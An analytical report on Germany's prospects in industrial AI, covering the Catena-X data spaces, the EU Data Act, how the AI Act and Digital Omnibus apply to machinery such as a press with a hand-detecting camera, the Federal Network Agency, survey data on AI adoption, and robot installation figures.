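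Catena-X has attracted large companies, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Renault and Volvo, which are members of the association behind it. Catena-X's *Cyber Threats and Market Volatility Signal New Reality for Global Automotive Industry* (2026) reports that eight of the world's ten largest suppliers were in the network in February 2026. European carmakers increasingly require their suppliers to join. But the International Data Spaces Association, which is behind the main data-space standards, estimates that cost and complexity shut 95 per cent of small and medium-sized companies out of data spaces (Podszun et al.).

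Reiche's ministry is funding a 23-million-euro programme to bring companies into data spaces. A company can receive up to 15,000 euros for joining Catena-X and exchanging certificates through it, and up to another 15,000 euros for a second use, according to Catena-X's *23-Millionen-€ Data Space Accelerator gestartet* (2026). Even if the entire budget went on full payments of 30,000 euros, it would reach only about 770 companies.

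For industrial AI, what companies exchange matters more than how many take part. ap Verlag's *Daten teilen, Wertschöpfung steigern* lists tracing quality problems, calculating a product's carbon footprint and filling in battery passports as the three main uses of Catena-X. From 18 February 2027 the EU requires such a passport, a digital record of a battery's materials and manufacture, for every new electric-car battery, which gives companies a strong reason to join. None of the three uses requires a supplier to share the vibration data or camera images that would train a better defect detector. Catena-X shows that competitors can agree on common rules, and the same connections could later carry training data. So far, though, its main purpose is paperwork that customers and regulators demand.

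The government's wider programme, Manufacturing-X, is meant to extend data spaces to other industries, and one of its projects, Factory-X, covers production. In January 2026 two companies announced one of the first demonstrations of data exchange between Factory-X and Catena-X, using a model factory in Kaiserslautern. German Edge Cloud's *Catena-X meets Factory-X* (2026) describes a data hub inside the factory that first collects the machines' readings, adds context and puts them into a standard structure. A company that joins a data space therefore still has to organise its own data.

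### Why few companies share

Bitkom surveyed 605 companies with at least 20 employees in March and April 2025 for *Data Economy und Data Act* (2025). It found that 41 per cent obtained data from others, but only 16 per cent offered any, and 9 per cent used a data space. Among companies with 500 or more employees, a third offered data. Most of the data companies obtained had little to do with factories. Market data was the most common type, at 76 per cent, while 24 per cent obtained machine data and another 18 per cent said they needed it but didn't have it.

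Companies that offered no data most often blamed data protection law (56 per cent), followed by uncertainty about whether sharing is legal (42 per cent) and fear of giving away trade secrets by accident (31 per cent). Only 13 per cent said they didn't want to strengthen competitors. Data protection law is an odd reason to withhold machine data, because the temperature of a die is not personal information. It can become personal when a record also shows who was operating the press, but a company can often remove that detail. Clearer legal advice might therefore achieve more than new law. ZEW, an economic research institute in Mannheim, surveyed about 1,400 companies in manufacturing and the information sector and also found that many were unsure what they would gain from sharing.

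Competition law is a more serious obstacle when rivals want to share data. If two makers of brake parts share machine data, each may be able to work out the other's output and costs, and they can be fined for such an exchange. Podszun and colleagues write that the authorities have begun to give more weight to the benefits of sharing data for AI, but that it is still unclear what the law allows.

The commission wanted to make data spaces more attractive by having the state put its own data into them. It also suggested that companies should have to contribute data if they want to use a data space, and possibly if they receive public money. Public data would help most in fields such as transport, where an AI model can use information on weather and roadworks to predict traffic jams, but it would do little for a forging press. A duty to contribute addresses the right problem, since everybody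 would prefer to take data without giving any. But companies can meet it with their least useful records, and those with the best data have the most reason to stay out of the data space.

### Training together without moving the data

Federated learning avoids some of these problems, because companies can use it to train a joint model while each keeps its data at home. A coordinator sends every plant the same model. Each plant trains it on its own data and sends back only the changed parameters. The coordinator averages them, giving more weight to plants with more data, and sends out the result for the next round. With three plants, the calculation for each parameter w is:

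new w = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃)

Here n is the number of recordings at each plant. Suppose the plants have 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 recordings and get values of 2.0, 1.0 and 1.5 for one parameter. The new value is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.4. The coordinator repeats this for every parameter, often over hundreds of rounds.

Images and recordings never leave the plant, but an expert can sometimes reconstruct parts of the training data from the parameters. Encryption that shows the coordinator only the average of the plants' parameters reduces this risk. The plants also have to label their data in the same way. If one rejects every scratch longer than 0.1 millimetres and another accepts scratches up to 0.5 millimetres, the joint model learns a standard that suits neither. Encryption also can't solve the commercial problem that a plant with unusually good data helps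 its rivals more than they help it.

### Who controls a machine's data

Suppose a German company builds an industrial press and sells it to a car-parts supplier in Bavaria. In the past, the maker often controlled the data in practice because the press sent it to the maker's servers. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, gives the supplier rights over that data.

| Party | Role in the Data Act | What it may do |
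|---|---|---|
| Car supplier | User | Get the data free of charge and pass them to others |
| Press maker | Manufacturer, often also data holder | Use non-personal data only by agreement with the user |
| Software company | Provider of a related service, possibly also data holder | The same, for data it holds |
| Maintenance or AI company | Third party | Receive data at the user's request, but not to build a competing press |

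The data holder is whoever actually has access to the data, as Haufe's *Vereinfachter Datenzugang für Wohnungsunternehmen* explains, and one company can have several of these roles at once. New products sold since 12 September 2026 must be designed so that the user can access their data. According to DATEV's *Handlungsbedarf für steuerliche Berater*, makers can no longer reserve access for themselves, but they still decide which data a machine generates. A maker of presses that fears competition could therefore install fewer sensors, which would leave everyone with less data.

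The law helps German manufacturers that operate machines but weakens the position of German companies that build them. It treats German and foreign operators alike, so Tesla has the same rights to the data from German machines in its factory near Berlin as Volkswagen has in Wolfsburg.

The Data Act does exclude some technology giants. Users can't invoke it to have data sent to a "gatekeeper", a company that the EU has designated as controlling access to digital markets. The commission wants to keep this restriction. Podszun and colleagues list Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft as gatekeepers, so the restriction doesn't cover OpenAI, Anthropic or Nvidia. Manufacturers can also still store their data in Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, as many do. Podszun and colleagues warn that such providers can in practice dictate the terms on which companies access their own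 data.

The Federal Network Agency supervises the Data Act in Germany, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt Aufsicht über EU Data Act*. FIGIEFA's *One year of the Data Act* (2026) noted that EU lawmakers were already considering amendments around the law's first anniversary, so the rules may soon change again.

### Factories in other countries

German machine builders export much of their output. When a German press runs in a factory in China, the EU's Data Act gives its maker no right to the readings, so access depends on the contract and Chinese law. The Chinese operator, meanwhile, gets data on the same process as a German operator would.

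Larkin (2026), in *World's first automotive data route between Europe and China established*, reports that companies need approval from China's internet regulator to export industrial data that the state classes as important. Approval can take up to five months and may be refused. Catena-X has found a Chinese company, Zhonglian, to run its network in China. Operations are due to start in mid-November 2026, with battery passports as the first use. Huawei, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft also belong to Catena-X. Membership doesn't let them read anyone's data, since each owner decides on access, but a network that needs partners worldwide can hardly also serve to keep German data from foreign companies.

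China also has far more production to record. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 newly installed industrial robots in China in 2024 and about 27,000 in Germany, though German factories may have many robots per employee. Reiche's argument about the depth of manufacturing also applies to Chinese companies. The carmaker BYD makes its own batteries, motors and many of its chips, so it can follow a fault through several stages of production without asking other companies for data. German carmakers buy most of a car's value from suppliers. Because Germany's manufacturing depth is spread across many companies, they need agreements such as Catena-X more than BYD does. Tesla has vehicle data recorded by millions of cars.

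German companies are more likely to have an exclusive advantage in specialised fields, where a few of them make a product that hardly anyone else can. A maker of optical components for chip production, for instance, has data that Chinese companies cannot get from making cars, however many they make.

### How much data a model needs

In many machine-learning tasks, the error falls roughly as a power of the amount of data:

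error ≈ a × n⁻ᵇ

Here n is the number of examples, while a and b depend on the task. If b is 0.3, a company needs ten times as much data to halve its error and a hundred times as much to quarter it. The formula applies only if the new examples resemble the old ones, so recordings from a different type of press may not help at all.

The experiments on industrial models suggest that the relevance of the data matters more than the amount. GPT-6 Astra designed much worse fault-detection programs without access to a machine's measurements. On the servo press, a foundation model pre-trained on data from many fields was no more accurate than a small network trained only on that press. A manufacturer needs data from its own machines, but a modest amount can be enough, and a huge pool of other companies' data doesn't guarantee a better model. None of these experiments tested the kind of pool Stark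 has in mind, which would combine data from many companies that run the same process.

Data also go out of date when production changes, as with the Siemens circuit boards, so a large archive is less useful than a steady supply of recent, well-labelled examples. This gives companies that operate factories an advantage over software companies, but the advantage is not specific to Germany.

Engineers can replace some real data with simulated data. They can draw scratches on pictures of good parts and know where each scratch is without paying anyone to label it. They can also let thousands of virtual robots practise at once. A newcomer could produce 30 examples of the rare defect in an afternoon instead of waiting 300 days. However, these examples only show defects that the engineers thought of, and a real scratch may reflect light differently. Robot models also perform worse on real arms than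 on simulated ones. Engineers need measurements from real machines to make a simulation accurate and to check its results, so simulation lowers the value of a large archive more than it lowers the value of access to a working production line.

General video is another substitute for industrial data. If the approach Black Forest Labs took with its robot model works widely, a company without factories could do most of the training itself and would need industrial data only for the last step.

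The government's plan to build open models with Nvidia also makes German data less exclusive. A Chinese manufacturer could take a model trained on German data and adapt it with recordings from its own machines. German companies would keep their raw data, but their competitors would get part of the benefit from it.

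## Whether the AI Act and the regulator help industrial AI

The EU AI Act sets some of the conditions under which companies can sell AI in Europe. Reiche counted the Act among Germany's advantages, but *Reiche sieht Potenzial für KI in der deutschen Industrie* gives no reason. She came closer to an explanation in her foreword to the April report by Podszun and colleagues, where she wrote that Germany could watch others set the standards or help to write the rules of the AI age, and that it should become a leading location for trustworthy AI. She also wrote there that the state should not regulate every development in advance, and that Germany must not be a "Regulierungsmuseum" (museum of regulation).

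The competition and AI commission had criticised the work the Act creates. In its second principle, it wanted the government to support strict enforcement of laws that make fair competition possible, such as competition law and the EU's Digital Markets Act, and to simplify laws with other protective aims, such as the AI Act and the GDPR. In recommendation 13, on a "regulatory breathing space", it asked for longer transition periods for the AI Act and for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected products. It also wanted the AI Act to treat AI sold to businesses differently from AI sold to consumers.

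The dates may explain part of the contradiction. The commission reported in April. An amendment that largely removes machines from the Act took effect on 27 July, and Reiche spoke to dpa two weeks later. If she was praising the amended law, the advantage she saw may be that less of the Act now applies to German machine builders.

### A press that stops for a hand

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as rating citizens by their social behaviour, and leaves most others almost alone. In between are "high-risk" systems, whose makers have to meet strict requirements. Some systems are high-risk because of where people use them, for example in managing workers or running critical infrastructure. AI in a product is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

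1. It is a safety component of a product that certain EU safety laws cover, or is itself such a product.
2. Those laws require an independent body to assess the product before the maker can sell it.

Suppose the maker of a metal press mounts a camera above the tool. A neural network detects hands in the picture and stops the press when one comes too close. The network's purpose is to prevent injuries, so it is a safety component. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, requires an independent assessment of safety components with "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. The hand detector appears to meet both conditions. The maker could argue that a network that stops learning before delivery no longer evolves, but would be taking a considerable legal risk. A conventional light curtain, which stops the press when a hand interrupts a beam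 of light, contains no AI and so raises none of these questions.

A second camera that only checks finished parts for scratches is not high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made explicit that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation, automation or convenience is not a safety component. Being inside a machine does not by itself give AI a safety function either. These exclusions cover most of the inspection and failure-prediction models in a typical factory.

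Despite the exemption, AI still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people. If the example plant makes brake parts, a crack that the camera misses could eventually injure a driver. The Omnibus does not specify whether the danger has to come from the machine or can come from the part it makes. The high-risk rules probably wouldn't apply to the camera anyway, because ordinary inspection equipment doesn't need an independent assessment.

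The same camera can become high-risk if the plant starts using its pictures to rate how well each operator works, because the software is then a tool for managing workers.

| AI in the plant | High-risk? | Source of the duties | Duties apply from | Supervisor in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the press for a hand | Yes | Machinery Regulation, once amended | 2 August 2028 at the latest | State authorities for machinery |
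| Checks parts for scratches | No | No high-risk duties | – | – |
| Rates the operators' work | Yes | AI Act | 2 December 2027 | Federal Network Agency |

### What the maker has to document and test

Under the original Act, the maker of the hand detector would have had to follow the AI Act and the machinery rules side by side. Now the European Commission has to add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these have to reflect the main duties in the AI Act. The maker can therefore already see roughly what is coming:

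- **Risks.** The maker has to work out how the detector could fail, for instance because of a dark glove, oil on the lens or a hand half hidden by the part, and reduce each risk.
- **Data.** The training and test pictures have to represent the conditions in which customers will use the press.
- **Records.** The maker has to write technical documentation and instructions, and the system has to log its own operation.
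- **Performance.** The detector has to be accurate, robust and secure against attacks, and people must be able to oversee it.
- **After the sale.** The maker needs a quality management system, has to monitor how the detector performs in customers' factories, and must report serious incidents.

Testing is likely to be the hardest part. The AI Act demands an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no figure, so suppose the maker wants to show that the detector misses fewer than one hand in 100,000. If the true rate were exactly one in 100,000, the chance of getting through n independent tests without a miss would be:

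(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This falls below 5 per cent at about 300,000 tests. The maker would need to test the network on that many varied pictures of hands without a single miss, and repeat much of the work after changing the network.

A careful company would do most of this without an AI Act, because it is liable if its press injures someone. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until the EU publishes harmonised ones, which count as proof of compliance. It also advises them to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. The AI rules mainly add record-keeping, monitoring and reporting.

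The timing is a bigger problem for the maker. From January 2027 the hand detector will need an independent assessment under the Machinery Regulation, but the AI requirements may not follow until August 2028. A company that starts developing a press now may finish it after that date, so it has to design for rules that the European Commission hasn't written yet. Once those rules exist, it may use standards developed for the AI Act to show that it complies, but those standards are late too.

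### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The AI Act has an annex that lists product safety laws in two sections. The Act's duties apply directly to products covered by Section A, but apply to those covered by Section B only through the product's own safety law. In its *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), ZVEI, the association of Germany's electrical and digital industry, argued for moving the thirteen laws in Section A to Section B. It wanted a single assessment for each product with the same level of protection, and had the support of 48 industry associations. According to ZVEI, the European Parliament adopted this position on 26 March 2026.

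The German government also sought easier European rules for industrial AI. Chancellor Merz called for them at the Hannover Messe in April, as heise online's *Chancellor Merz* reported. Digital Minister Wildberger (2026), in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung, Dr. Karsten Wildberger*, complained that the member states' proposal did not go far enough and rejected double requirements for industries that already have their own rules. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May. Two weeks later Merz (2026), in *Rede von Bundeskanzler Friedrich Merz beim Verband der Elektro- und Digitalindustrie*, said his government had worked to exempt machines largely from the Act and that Germany could now make full use of AI's opportunities in this industry.

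Industry got only part of what it wanted. ZVEI had named machinery, radio equipment and medical devices as the most important of the thirteen laws, but only machinery moved to Section B. For the other products, the European Commission has to specify by 2 August 2027 which AI duties it will limit because the product's own law already gives equal protection. Companies get this relief only once the Commission has done so, as the Bavarian business association vbw notes in its guide *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Makers of wireless equipment did get an immediate clarification that a product doesn't become high-risk if it needs an independent assessment only because of radio interference that poses no danger to people.

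The Omnibus also granted the longer transition periods that the competition and AI commission had requested. The start date for duties on sensitive uses, such as managing workers, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. EU lawmakers attributed the delays to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. They did not adopt a general distinction between business and consumer products. Such a distinction would have made little sense for the industrial press, because a business buys it but a worker's hand is at risk.

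In December 2026, therefore, no company has to meet the high-risk requirements yet, but the bans, the rules for general-purpose models and most of the transparency rules already apply. A softened training duty also applies, under which companies have to support their staff's knowledge of AI but needn't guarantee any particular level. The old machinery directive covers the press for a few more weeks. Ciupek (2026) writes in *Wenn KI die Fabrik öffnet* that from 2027 connected machines will have to be secure when they leave the factory, while AI is creating new connections between factories and the cloud.

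Machine builders also lose a right to information from their suppliers by leaving the Act. The Act obliges companies that supply models or components for a high-risk system to give the system's maker the information and technical access it needs to comply, and the Omnibus made breaches punishable by fines. The European Commission does not have to carry this duty over into machinery law, so a press maker that buys its vision model from an American company may have to negotiate for information that a maker of medical devices can demand.

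### The Federal Network Agency

Germany's law for implementing the AI Act passed the Bundestag on 11 June and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 10 July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026). It took effect on 29 July. The Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that it would check whether AI in radio equipment and in sensitive areas, including some systems for managing workers, complies with the Act. It also receives complaints, represents Germany in dealings with other European authorities and runs a centre that coordinates the German authorities.

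The agency does not supervise the press, however. Where EU law already regulates a type of product, the existing authorities remain responsible, and for machinery these belong to the sixteen federal states. The government chose this deliberately. In a speech that the Bundesregierung (2026) published in March, Wildberger said Germany would not create a new "KI-Superbehörde" (AI super-authority) with huge overhead. Machine builders keep the inspectors they know, but those inspectors now have to assess neural networks, and the sixteen states may reach different conclusions. The coordination centre is meant to prevent that. In the Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, law professor Philipp Hacker praised an earlier draft of the law for trying to give companies a one-stop shop at the agency. Machine builders are still supervised by the state authorities and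 can use the agency mainly to ask questions.

The agency's AI Service Desk has an online tool that gives a first estimate of a system's risk level, so a small company that makes inspection cameras could quickly find out that it probably has no high-risk duties. In its *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), the KI Bundesverband welcomed having a permanent contact for start-ups and smaller companies. In a resolution accompanying the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Bundestag called for regular reviews of how efficient and practical the agency's advice is, and for the agency to develop ways of measuring this. It made the request subject to the available budget and promised no extra money.

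The agency is also setting up a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can develop and test an AI system under its guidance before selling it. EU law requires every member state to have one running by 2 August 2027. Makers of the hand detector may have to wait longer. Under the Omnibus, the sandbox rules apply to high-risk AI in machines only to the extent that the European Commission has added the AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and it might not do so until 2028. Makers of the quality camera don't face this obstacle, but they also have much less need for a sandbox.

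A maker might prefer to test the detector in a customer's factory. For systems still directly under the Act, the draft German law allowed such a test if the authority did not answer within 30 days, according to the KI Bundesverband. For machines, the Omnibus lets each country decide whether to allow tests in real conditions. A country that allows them has to adopt detailed rules and notify the European Commission first.

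When the law took effect, Klaus Müller, the agency's president, said the agency sees itself as an enabler and a point of contact for the whole AI ecosystem. He didn't mention industrial AI in particular. He may have given Reiche a more specific assurance in private, but the agency's published tasks give it more influence over software that manages workers than over the intelligent machines she was talking about.

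### Trust, costs and legal certainty

The best argument that the Act could help German industry comes from the TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies and opposed the exemption for machines. Its head, Joachim Bühler, said Europe was using the Act to develop industrial AI standards for the world market, and that moving machines out of the Act would delay this work because the legal basis is missing for now. If buyers in Brazil or Japan came to trust a European certificate, a German press maker that already had one could sell there more easily. Bühler's members would earn money from such certificates, but the argument doesn't depend on that. It fits Reiche's foreword, in which she wanted Germany to help write the rules, but her government pushed for the exemption that, in Bühler's view, is depriving Europe of this chance.

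Even a respected certificate would give Germany only a limited advantage. A Chinese company that sells presses in the EU has to meet the same requirements and can advertise the same certificate. German companies might get used to the rules sooner because more of their customers are in Europe. German engineers can also influence the standards while committees are still writing them, but they would have to do so before August 2028 to gain much.

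Siemens chief executive Roland Busch, however, called the Act one reason the company can't go full speed in Europe. Industriemagazin's *Künstliche Intelligenz* reports that he and SAP head Christian Klein also objected to overlaps with other digital laws. They gave the interview before the Omnibus, which has since removed the main overlap for machines and confirmed that much factory software isn't high-risk. Busch's complaint is therefore weaker today, though it still applies to medical devices.

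Compliance costs smaller companies more per machine because much of the work is the same however many machines they sell. Suppose testing and documenting one design costs 200,000 euros. A company that sells 2,000 presses pays 100 euros per press, while a Mittelstand company that builds ten special presses pays 20,000 euros per press. The Omnibus allows smaller companies to use simpler documentation under the AI Act, but they can't skip the tests.

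ZVEI's practical examples show that duplicate procedures exist, but not how common they are or how often the rules delay a product. Unclear law can also hold companies back. In Bitkom's survey on data sharing, companies cited legal uncertainty far more often than fear of helping competitors as a reason not to share. European technology companies were also considerably uncertain about the AI Act in March 2026, according to *Stellungnahme KI VO*, Kilian's (2026) statement for the Bundestag.

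Whether the Omnibus reduced this uncertainty is disputed. Bitkom's Susanne Dehmel said in *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026) that the deal avoids duplicate testing and that its later deadlines give companies more legal certainty, although she thought it should have gone further. Bühler expected more bureaucracy because each type of product would have different requirements, procedures and deadlines. Dehmel is right about the quality camera, since its maker now has a clear answer, but Bühler is right about the hand detector at least until the European Commission publishes the new machinery requirements. After that, a single set of rules for the press could well be simpler than two.

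Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that businesses unanimously welcomed the later deadlines, while consumer advocates feared weaker protection. Köver's *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026) also describes the deal as a softening of the Act. For the worker at the press, the loss is probably small, because machinery law already requires a safe press and the new AI requirements must provide protection consistent with the Act. The worker has more reason to object to the delay for software that rates employees. Its makers have sixteen more months to meet the high-risk requirements, and machinery law does not cover unfair ratings in the meantime.

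## How far German industry has got with AI

Reiche's last reason for confidence was that companies want to use the opportunity. The share of German companies that use AI has risen quickly, but much of that use is in offices, and most surveys provide little information about AI in factories.

### How many companies use AI

In 2026, 37 per cent of German companies with at least ten employees used AI, up from 26 per cent a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Destatis, the Federal Statistical Office, asks companies every year which AI technologies they use. In 2021, the first year it asked, the share was 11 per cent, according to Wagner's *Jedes fünfte Unternehmen setzt künstliche Intelligenz ein* (2024). About 18,000 companies answered the survey in 2024, according to the Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Mehr deutsche Unternehmen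 nutzen KI*.

The ifo Institute in Munich, which surveys several thousand companies a month, found a much higher share of companies using AI. The share was almost 55 per cent in June 2026, up from just under 41 per cent a year earlier, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Mehr als Hälfte der deutschen Unternehmen nutzt Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). In manufacturing it was 58.7 per cent, according to trend's *Ifo*. Bitkom's *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026) reported a share of 41 per cent in March for companies with at least 20 employees, up from 17 per cent the year before.

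Two other surveys found lower shares. The state-owned development bank KfW surveyed the Mittelstand, including very small firms, and found that 20 per cent used AI at some point between 2022 and 2024 (KfW Research, *Small and medium-sized enterprises are increasingly using artificial intelligence*, 2026). Friedrich and Kagerl (2026), of the employment research institute IAB, counted only generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They found that 24 per cent of establishments used it in 2025, up from 5 per cent in 2023.

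| Survey | Period | Companies covered | Share using AI | By company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destatis | 2026 | 10 or more employees | 37% | 10–49 employees: 33%; 50–249: 49%; 250 or more: 73% |
| ifo | Published June 2026 | Companies in ifo's business surveys | almost 55% | Small: 51%; medium: 47%; large: 67% |
| Bitkom | Published March 2026 | 20 or more employees | 41% | – |
| KfW Research | 2022–2024 | Mittelstand | 20% | Under 5 employees: 19%; over 50: 36% |
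| Friedrich and Kagerl | 2025 | Establishments, generative AI only | 24% | More common in large ones |

The surveys differ partly because one that ends in 2024 misses the two years in which use grew fastest. Company size also matters, but it can't explain why 51 per cent of small companies use AI in ifo's survey and only 33 per cent in Destatis's. The wording of the question may play a part too. KfW's survey defines AI as systems that can act and improve by themselves (Zimmermann 2026, *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand*), so a manufacturer whose defect detector doesn't learn after installation might reasonably answer that it doesn't use AI.

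The surveys disagree even more about whether the remaining companies want AI. In Bitkom's survey another 48 per cent were planning or discussing its use, which leaves only 11 per cent with no interest. In ifo's survey the corresponding figure is 7 per cent. But Destatis found that only 18 per cent of the companies without AI had ever considered using it. By that count about half of all German companies neither use AI nor have considered it. Statistik Austria (2026) reports a similar result for Austria, where 77 per cent of companies without AI had not considered it.

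A company can "discuss" AI without using it, and companies that are interested in technology may be more willing to answer a digital association's questions, so the Destatis figures are probably more accurate for the economy as a whole. Reiche's remark fits large companies much better than small ones, because almost three quarters of large companies already use AI.

In 2025, 26 per cent of German businesses used AI, above the European Union average of 20 per cent. The share was higher in Denmark (42 per cent), Finland (37.8 per cent) and Sweden (35 per cent), according to TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). In the United States, about 18 per cent of businesses had introduced AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data cited by KfW Research (2026). The American survey covers different businesses and uses different questions,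 so these figures don't show that Germany is ahead.

### Office chatbots and factory AI

These surveys count a company as an AI user whether it uses ChatGPT to write advertisements or a neural network to check brake parts. The first kind of use is more common. Destatis found that 35 per cent of the companies that use AI use it for marketing or sales, 31 per cent for administration or management, and 28 per cent for accounting and finance. The most widely used AI technologies generate images, video or sound.

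In 2024, production was among the three main purposes for which companies used AI. According to Wagner, 25 per cent of AI users applied it to production or service processes that year. As 20 per cent of companies used AI, this was 5 per cent of all companies. Production was no longer among the three main purposes in 2026, so its share of AI users should be below the 28 per cent for accounting, or at most about 10 per cent of all companies. Even that figure includes service companies, such as an insurer that uses AI to process claims.

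In KfW's survey, Zimmermann separates manufacturers in research-intensive branches, such as machine building, from other manufacturers. The table shows the percentage of Mittelstand companies that used each technology between 2022 and 2024.

| Technology | Research-intensive manufacturing | Other manufacturing | All branches, 50 or more employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text or speech | 16 | 12 | 25 |
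| Analysing text | 12 | 8 | 23 |
| Automating workflows or supporting decisions | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Recognising speech | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Analysing data with machine learning | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Recognising or generating images | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Moving machines autonomously | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The row on data analysis includes failure prediction, and the row on images includes visual inspection. Both rows also include office work, such as analysing customers' orders or generating a picture for a website, so no more than a few per cent of manufacturers in the Mittelstand can have used AI for failure prediction or visual inspection in the years before 2025. Zimmermann suggests that data analysis is rare because it requires usable data from inside the company and some knowledge of statistics, neither of which is needed to use a chatbot.

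Bitkom has a far higher figure for industry. Of the industrial companies it surveyed, 40 per cent use AI to control and plan production, and another 38 per cent plan to. The two surveys are hard to reconcile completely. KfW gives a workshop with four employees the same weight as a factory with 400, and its data are older. Bitkom's category is also broad enough to include software that schedules orders. Factory AI is probably common in large German companies and still rare in small ones. ifo also reports that it is becoming more important in quality control, production planning and maintenance.

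In ifo's survey, nearly three quarters of the companies that use AI pay for outside products, and 48.4 per cent use free ones. Only 18.7 per cent, or about 10 per cent of all companies, develop their own systems. IAB (2026) also found that only a small share of establishments train models with their own data. This weakens the argument that industrial data gives Germany an advantage, since most companies that use AI haven't yet trained anything on their own data.

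An American survey offers a better way to measure AI use in factories. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a mandatory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants. The survey covered AI use in six areas of work, including quality control, maintenance and production scheduling, and then separately covered technologies such as machine vision. Having both sets of questions helps to pick up AI use where managers know that their maintenance software uses AI but wouldn't think of it as machine learning. In 2021, 22.8 per cent of the plants used some form of AI, though most of these used little. A German survey with the same questions would be much more useful for judging Reiche's claim than another count of companies that use chatbots.

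### Robots in Germany, China and the United States

Robots are easier to count than AI systems, but they are only a rough guide to industrial AI because most industrial robots still run fixed programs. Still, a factory with many robots has machines that AI can control and that produce data for training it.

Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59 per cent of them in China, according to the newest figures from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). The newest figures for robots per worker are for 2024, from the IFR's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas*.

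| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 166 |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 307 |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 446 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 1,220 |
| Germany | 24,800 | −8% | 449 |

Germany has more robots per worker than China or the United States. It is also by far the largest robot market in the EU, with 41 per cent of new installations. But China installed 14 times as many robots as Germany in 2025, and its robot density is low only because its factories employ so many people. China's density grew by 17 per cent in 2024, while Germany's has grown by about 5 per cent a year since 2019. If both rates continued, China would catch up in about nine years.

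Lauer (2026) reports in *Nachfrage nach Robotik-Automation in Deutschland sinkt deutlich* that German demand for robots is falling, and that the federation expects another decline in 2026 before a recovery from 2027. The car industry bought 5,800 new robots in 2025, or 23 per cent of the total, down from 40 per cent in 2020. The federation's experts blame weaker demand for electric cars and political uncertainty, which makes companies reluctant to invest. Metalworking companies bought 13 per cent fewer robots than the year before. Germany has most of its production data and experience in these industries.

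#### Who makes the robots and the software

Germany is also losing ground in robot production. Production fell by 24 per cent to 23,700 robots in 2025, and exports by 37 per cent to 15,100, according to B&I's *International Federation of Robotics* (2026). One reason is that manufacturers are moving production closer to customers in other countries. Another is that foreign robot makers use Germany as a distribution centre for Europe, so weak European demand reduces exports from Germany. The decline therefore doesn't necessarily mean that German robots have become less competitive.

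Chinese manufacturers sold 195,000 robots in China alone, about eight times Germany's production. Their share of the Chinese market was 55 per cent, slightly less than in 2024. Germany's best-known robot maker, Kuka in Augsburg, has belonged to the Chinese company Midea since 2017. Kuka's engineers still work in Bavaria, but Midea receives the profits and makes the final decisions.

Germany is stronger in the equipment and software that control factories, and if it leads in industrial AI today, it is probably here. Siemens, one of the world's largest suppliers of factory automation, is adding AI assistants to its products and working with Nvidia on what it calls an operating system for industrial AI. DW reported that Bosch is spending about 2.9 billion dollars on AI-based technologies, mainly to improve quality control in manufacturing. Companies like these can sell AI to factories that already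 use their controllers, which a start-up or a language model developer cannot easily do.

Patents offer less support for the claim that Germany can lead in industrial AI, because it trails four other countries in international patent applications for AI. That ranking covers all kinds of AI, however, and Germany might rank higher for industrial uses alone because it has so many engineering companies.

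#### State support

China is also aiming at industrial AI, the field in which Reiche says Germany can lead. It launched a national robotics strategy ten years ago. Its new Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, directs AI research towards physical uses, above all robots, according to IFR (2026). Chinese factories already have around two million robots, about 4.5 times as many as Japan's, so developers have many machines on which to try new models.

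The United States has no comparable national strategy. According to IFR, the automation association A3 has proposed one to lawmakers, with a federal robotics office, tax incentives and a requirement that the government buy American robots. American companies lead in chips and general AI models without such a strategy, which is a reason not to judge a country's prospects by its official plans.

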